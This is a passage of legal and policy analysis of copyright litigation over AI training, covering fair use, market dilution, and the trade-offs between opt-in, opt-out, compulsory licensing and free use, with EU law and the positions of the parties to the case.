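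Two court decisions support considering uses one at a time. In Warhol, the Supreme Court stressed that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not another. In the Google case, the Second Circuit examined search, snippets and the copies given to libraries separately.

But the department is inconsistent about excluding outputs. It calls training transformative because the finished model can translate text, edit emails and write skits, and it counts scientific discoveries made with AI among the public benefits. If Stein credits training with the good that outputs do, he has reason to consider their harm too. The Third Circuit also declined to treat training in isolation. Ross had drawn that court's attention to the department's statement, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported, and lost four weeks after its publication.

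The department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible, which is the coalition's main subject, and it does not discuss Texaco. It argues that required fees would at least slow American companies down. It adds that publishers could still sell access to paywalled or very recent material even if training were fair use. That would preserve some of their AI income, but not fees for works a developer can already get without their help.

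### Market dilution

Market dilution is a theory of harm that does not depend on licences. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones, and readers who buy those may buy fewer human-written books, even if no AI novel copies a sentence. Chhabria thought this would defeat fair use in most cases, but Meta won because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Alsup rejected the theory and compared it to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. The Justice Department also rejects it, because copyright protects an author's expression and not a share of the romance market. If Stein accepts the theory and the evidence is good, the plaintiffs could win even if licensing were impossible.

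### What a finding that licensing works would change

If Stein accepted the coalition's account and found that developers could license books and newspaper archives at a reasonable cost, OpenAI would lose its argument that no practical market exists. If he also found training to be at most modestly transformative, the case would look much like Texaco, and the lost licensing fees could weigh heavily against the companies.

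The finding would also weaken the public-benefit argument for fair use. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor. If developers can pay for books and still build good models, requiring them to pay would not deprive the public of those models, though it might make them more expensive or delay their release.

Gaps in licensing would matter less in these cases than in the public debate. The plaintiffs are authors and publishers, most of whom can be found and sell their work for a living. Stein can decide whether OpenAI could have licensed a bestseller without deciding whether it could have licensed a forum thread from 2009. The fourth fair use factor is about the market for the copied work, although the companies will answer that he should consider how a ruling would affect everything they train on.

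However, under Bill Graham, and on Alsup's and Chhabria's reasoning, a lost licence fee does not count against fair use if the use is highly transformative. If Stein finds that training is highly transformative, he could rule for OpenAI on this part of the case without considering the coalition's evidence or deciding whether licensing works.

The finding also would not settle the authors' separate claim over pirated books. Their main complaint in that claim is that OpenAI took free copies from the site Library Genesis when it could have bought them. That complaint would hold even if nobody had ever sold a training licence.

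## Permission, payment and opting out

The coalition's argument to Judge Stein is about whether licensing works, while most of the Foundation's public statements are about consent. These are separate issues because a licensing system can pay people without asking their permission. A ruling that OpenAI should have bought licences would therefore not settle whether a novelist could have refused to sell one.

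Four quite different arrangements can pass for consent:

- Opt-in: a developer has to ask, and may train on a work only if the owner agrees.
- Opt-out: a developer may train on a work unless the owner has refused.
- Compulsory licence: the law lets a developer train on any work for a set fee, whether or not the owner agrees.
- Free use: a developer neither asks nor pays.

Some people defend free use by appealing to consent. In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, described content on the open web as "freeware" under a "social contract" dating from the 1990s. He made an exception for websites that had explicitly forbidden copying, which he called a grey area.

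| Arrangement | Who has to act | What silence means | What training an owner can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The developer, who must ask | No | All of it |
| Opt-out | The owner, who must refuse in a way the developer can find | Yes | Any that starts after the refusal |
| Compulsory licence | The developer, who must pay, and the owner, who must claim the money | Yes, for a fee | Only unpaid training |
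| Free use | Nobody | Yes | None |

Under all four, the owner could still sue over an output that reproduces the work.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished "property rules" from "liability rules". Under a property rule, nobody can take what you own until you agree on a price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement but must pay what a court or an agency thinks it is worth. Opt-in is a property rule, and a compulsory licence is a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules were useful where bargaining would cost too much, which is also OpenAI's complaint about licensing. High bargaining costs are at least as good a reason to make OpenAI pay a set fee as they are for its own conclusion that it should owe nothing.

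The Foundation's principle is opt-in. Blanchett says on its home page that "consent must be the first consideration", and in the brief she wants people to ask her first. In practice, the registry is closer to opt-out, because its three settings apply only to people who have registered, and most people haven't. If a developer treats a missing record as a yes, the registry is an opt-out system. Treating it as a no would mean discarding almost everything the developer collects, which no US law requires. A compulsory licence would conflict with both the principle and the registry, since the "prohibited" setting would have no effect.

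### Five hard cases

The choice between a veto and a payment matters mainly for a novelist who would refuse to let her books be used for AI training at any price, because a high enough fee would satisfy almost anyone else. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith effectively took this position when he turned down HarperCollins, joking that he would do it for a billion dollars. Opt-in protects such a novelist as long as she hasn't signed the rights away. Opt-out protects her only if the developer sees her refusal in time and connects it with every copy of the book, including pirated ones. A compulsory licence would pay her but not let her refuse, and free use would give her neither payment nor a veto.

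All four arrangements have the same result for an actor whose studio licenses a film over her objections. The studio owns the copyright, so it agrees, refuses or collects the fee. Musicians are already in a similar position. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. The union bases its claim on its collective bargaining agreement with the labels, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. It also accuses the labels of refusing to say which recordings they licensed. Warner replied in July that no contract entitles the union's members to any of the AI revenue, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

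Yet *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Wolff, Sholder and Safran, 2026) describes Warner's deal with one of those AI companies, Udio, as "opt-in". When Warner announced its deal with the other, Suno, it promised artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their voices, likenesses and compositions in new AI-generated music. That promise gives a choice to the singer whose name is on the record, but it does not mention the session violinist or AI training.

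Suppose an author died in 1995 and her copyrights passed to seven grandchildren in four countries. Her later novels stay in copyright until the end of 2065. Opt-in keeps them out of training data unless a developer finds the heirs. One heir may be enough, because in the United States a co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without the others. A grandson who never met her could agree even if the other six objected. Opt-out lets the books in, because none of the heirs knows there is anything to refuse. A compulsory licence suits this case best, because a collecting society can hold the money while it looks for the heirs. The Foundation's idea of consent fits it badly, because nobody can ask the author.

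Opt-in would protect a wedding photographer who has a thousand pictures on her website and has never heard of the registry, but opt-out would not. Opt-out works much better for people with representatives. When OpenAI updated its video generator Sora in autumn 2025, the talent agency WME told the company that all its clients were opting out (Lee, 2025, *WME opts clients out of AI video tool*). The photographer has no agency to do that for her. A compulsory licence would entitle her to a fee, but she would have to know to claim it. Under the American system for streamed songs, unclaimed royalties eventually go to known copyright owners in proportion to their market share. A similar rule for pictures could send her money to a large picture agency.

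The last case is a musician who writes songs with an AI tool and wants its developer to train it on as much music as possible. She can license her own songs under any arrangement but can't consent for anyone else, so opt-in would probably give her the tool trained on the least music. Free use suits her as a user, but it wouldn't pay her for her songs. A compulsory licence might suit her better, since it would give the tool a broad range of music and pay her for her own, though the tool would cost more. Not all musicians side with the plaintiffs. Hendrix lists one, Trevor Lawrence Jr., on the same brief for the defendants as the Chamber of Progress.

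### The opt-out in Europe

The European Union chose an opt-out for copyrighted works in 2019. Article 4 of its copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For works published online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Article 3 separately allows research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research, and owners cannot opt out.

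The non-profit LAION included a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke in a dataset of almost six billion captioned image links, which developers used to train image generators. His picture agency's website said in ordinary English that automated copying was forbidden. In December 2025 the appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because it did not consider such a sentence machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. Photographers without an agency to try to opt out for them would have had to know in 2021 to put a line of code on their own websites.

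The scope of Article 4 is also unclear, because legislators wrote it before ChatGPT existed. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the article did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had stored and could reproduce.

The opt-out was still in force in late 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had a duty under the AI Act to respect it since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that called for creators to be paid. It rejected a global licence that would have let developers train on everything for a flat fee, including work whose creators had opted out.

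In the United States, a machine-readable refusal carries much less weight. Ziff Davis, a digital publisher suing OpenAI in the litigation before Stein, argued that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed the robots.txt files on its websites. The court dismissed that claim because such instructions are "merely requests", as Kang notes. Ziff Davis can still sue for infringement, but its refusal may add little, because whether OpenAI needed permission depends on whether training is fair use, regardless of whether a publisher had a robots.txt file.

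### What other participants in the case want

Fischer reports that WME, which backs the plaintiffs, argues that AI companies should be allowed to use creative material but that the use "should be licensed". Taken literally, this would be compatible with a compulsory licence. But WME withdrew its clients from Sora, so it probably wants more than that, at least for faces and voices.

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFM and the two Writers Guilds filed a joint brief to defend what they describe as the rights and livelihoods of more than 250,000 workers. Kang reports that it quotes an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that better models would make genre novelists more worried about losing sales on Amazon. SAG-AFTRA and the guilds had already defended the right to refuse a licence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, where they signed a brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, a group of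 technology companies, publishers and other organisations. Ross had asked Thomson Reuters for a training licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. According to the coalition's brief, no rational developer would pay for training rights if it could be refused, copy the material through an intermediary and still claim fair use.

This is a good argument for an owner's veto, but in that case the owner was a multinational company protecting its market share. Most of the unions' members own little of the film, television and music they work on. A veto for studios and labels helps these members only if their contracts give them a say in its use.

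The split is clearest in music. The AFM and the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the major labels, both filed on the plaintiffs' side in Stein's court. In another New York federal case, the AFM is suing two of those labels over their AI deals. Both sides think AI companies should need permission to train on recordings, but they disagree about who should share in the money.

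Publishers want to negotiate, and in a passage that Albanese quotes, the Association of American Publishers and its co-signatories object to "replacing negotiated exchange with uncompensated use". This implies a veto, because either side in a real negotiation can refuse a deal, though the passage is mostly about value moving from publishers to the technology industry.

A court can also separate a veto from a payment when it decides on a remedy. Since 2006 the Supreme Court has barred judges from automatically granting an injunction to whoever wins an infringement case. If OpenAI lost, Stein could order it to pay damages without ordering it to stop using the works. The publishers and authors would then have money for past use and a stronger position in negotiations, but the novelist who would refuse at any price might still be unable to stop OpenAI from using her work.

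On the defendants' side, Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, argues that authors build on existing works and need fair use to protect learning, research and creative reuse. It warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The warning was about market dilution, but it also applies to vetoes. A right to refuse all automated analysis could stop a historian from searching ten thousand novels for changes in how people wrote about servants.

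The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) takes a similar view of competition. It argues in its brief that if readers choose AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from Bridgerton, the author Julia Quinn has no right under copyright law to keep those books off the market. The image generator company Midjourney and the video company Runway filed a brief arguing that generative AI drives human creativity and that the public benefits of training strongly favour fair use. PayAuthors notes that studios and artists are suing Midjourney. Runway argues that training can be fair use, but it has also paid to license Lionsgate's film library. These positions are consistent, since a studio can also provide files that aren't on the web.

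### The moral argument for consent

Nikki Hexum, the Foundation's chief executive, calls the right to decide whether AI can use one's work or identity "a basic human right". For creative work, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. People have a claim over what they make.
2. Training uses what they make for someone else's profit.
3. Payment alone does not replace the choice of whether to take part.

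If all three are true, a developer should ask before it trains.

The first premise is weak because the claim has always had limits. A reader can study a thriller to learn how its author builds suspense, then write a rival thriller without asking permission. Sag argues that courts have treated some machines much the same way for two decades, by allowing technical copying that doesn't communicate the author's expression to a new audience. His examples include plagiarism detectors and book search. On this view, authors own their sentences, but OpenAI owes them nothing for what a model extracts from those sentences as long as the model doesn't repeat them.

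One reply is that the reader did not copy the thriller, whereas OpenAI did. This matters legally but seems a weak moral point, because few authors would feel better if a developer could train a model without storing a copy. A better reply is based on scale. An author who publishes a book accepts that some readers will learn from it and a few will become rivals, but not that a company will learn from every thriller at once and sell the result to millions of people. The law on book search does not settle whether that is fair to her, because a search tool does not write thrillers. This reply supports giving authors some claim over training, but that claim could be a share of the money rather than a veto.

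The second premise is plainly true of OpenAI, which sells access to its models. But other artists' use of the models matters too. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, gives the example of Nettrice Gaskins, a Boston artist who makes Afrofuturist work with AI. Her portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler was on display at San Francisco's airport.

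EFF also objects that licensing would leave AI development to "the very few companies that can afford to make those deals" and give a veto to the relatively few owners who can offer them. If that is right, a consent rule would mostly move profits from large technology companies to large media companies. The AFM's lawsuit suggests the worry is realistic, since the union says its members got nothing when two labels licensed their recordings.

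Defenders of consent can answer that musicians get nothing from free use either, and neither do the labels. A bad contract between a label and its musicians is a reason to fix the contract. Individual owners can also license through a collective, as Swedish songwriters now can, and HarperCollins showed that a large publisher can ask its authors one by one. EFF is right, however, that "consent" is a misleading word for a studio's veto. An argument about a person's right to decide does not support a company that licenses her work against her wishes.

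The third premise separates the Foundation from people who mainly want to be paid. It has some intuitive force. A songwriter who hates a politician would not feel that a royalty made up for the use of her song at his rallies, and an author may feel the same about a machine meant to replace her. The usual objection is that refusals make models worse for everyone, and that the people who refuse are not a random sample. If careful newspapers refuse and propaganda sites don't, a developer will end up with a larger share of propaganda in its training data.

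There is some evidence that refusals can together noticeably reduce the text available for training. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited the websites behind several widely used training datasets. It found that over about a year, websites had closed off around 5 per cent of the text in one dataset, C4, to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was over 28 per cent. These restrictions were not necessarily final refusals, since some publishers that block crawlers also sell licences. The figures therefore measure how much text developers would lose if they respected every restriction and bought no licences.

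OpenAI's own argument to Stein weakens the objection when a single author refuses. If each work is an "infinitesimally small part" of the training data, leaving out one novel barely affects the model, but the refusal may matter a great deal to the novelist. Copyright also doesn't cover facts, so a developer that can't use one newspaper's report of an election can use another's. This answer fails when a few owners control most of the available training material. If the only two publishers of school textbooks in a small language refused, speakers of that language might get a much worse model, and a compulsory licence would be easier to justify there than for a novel.
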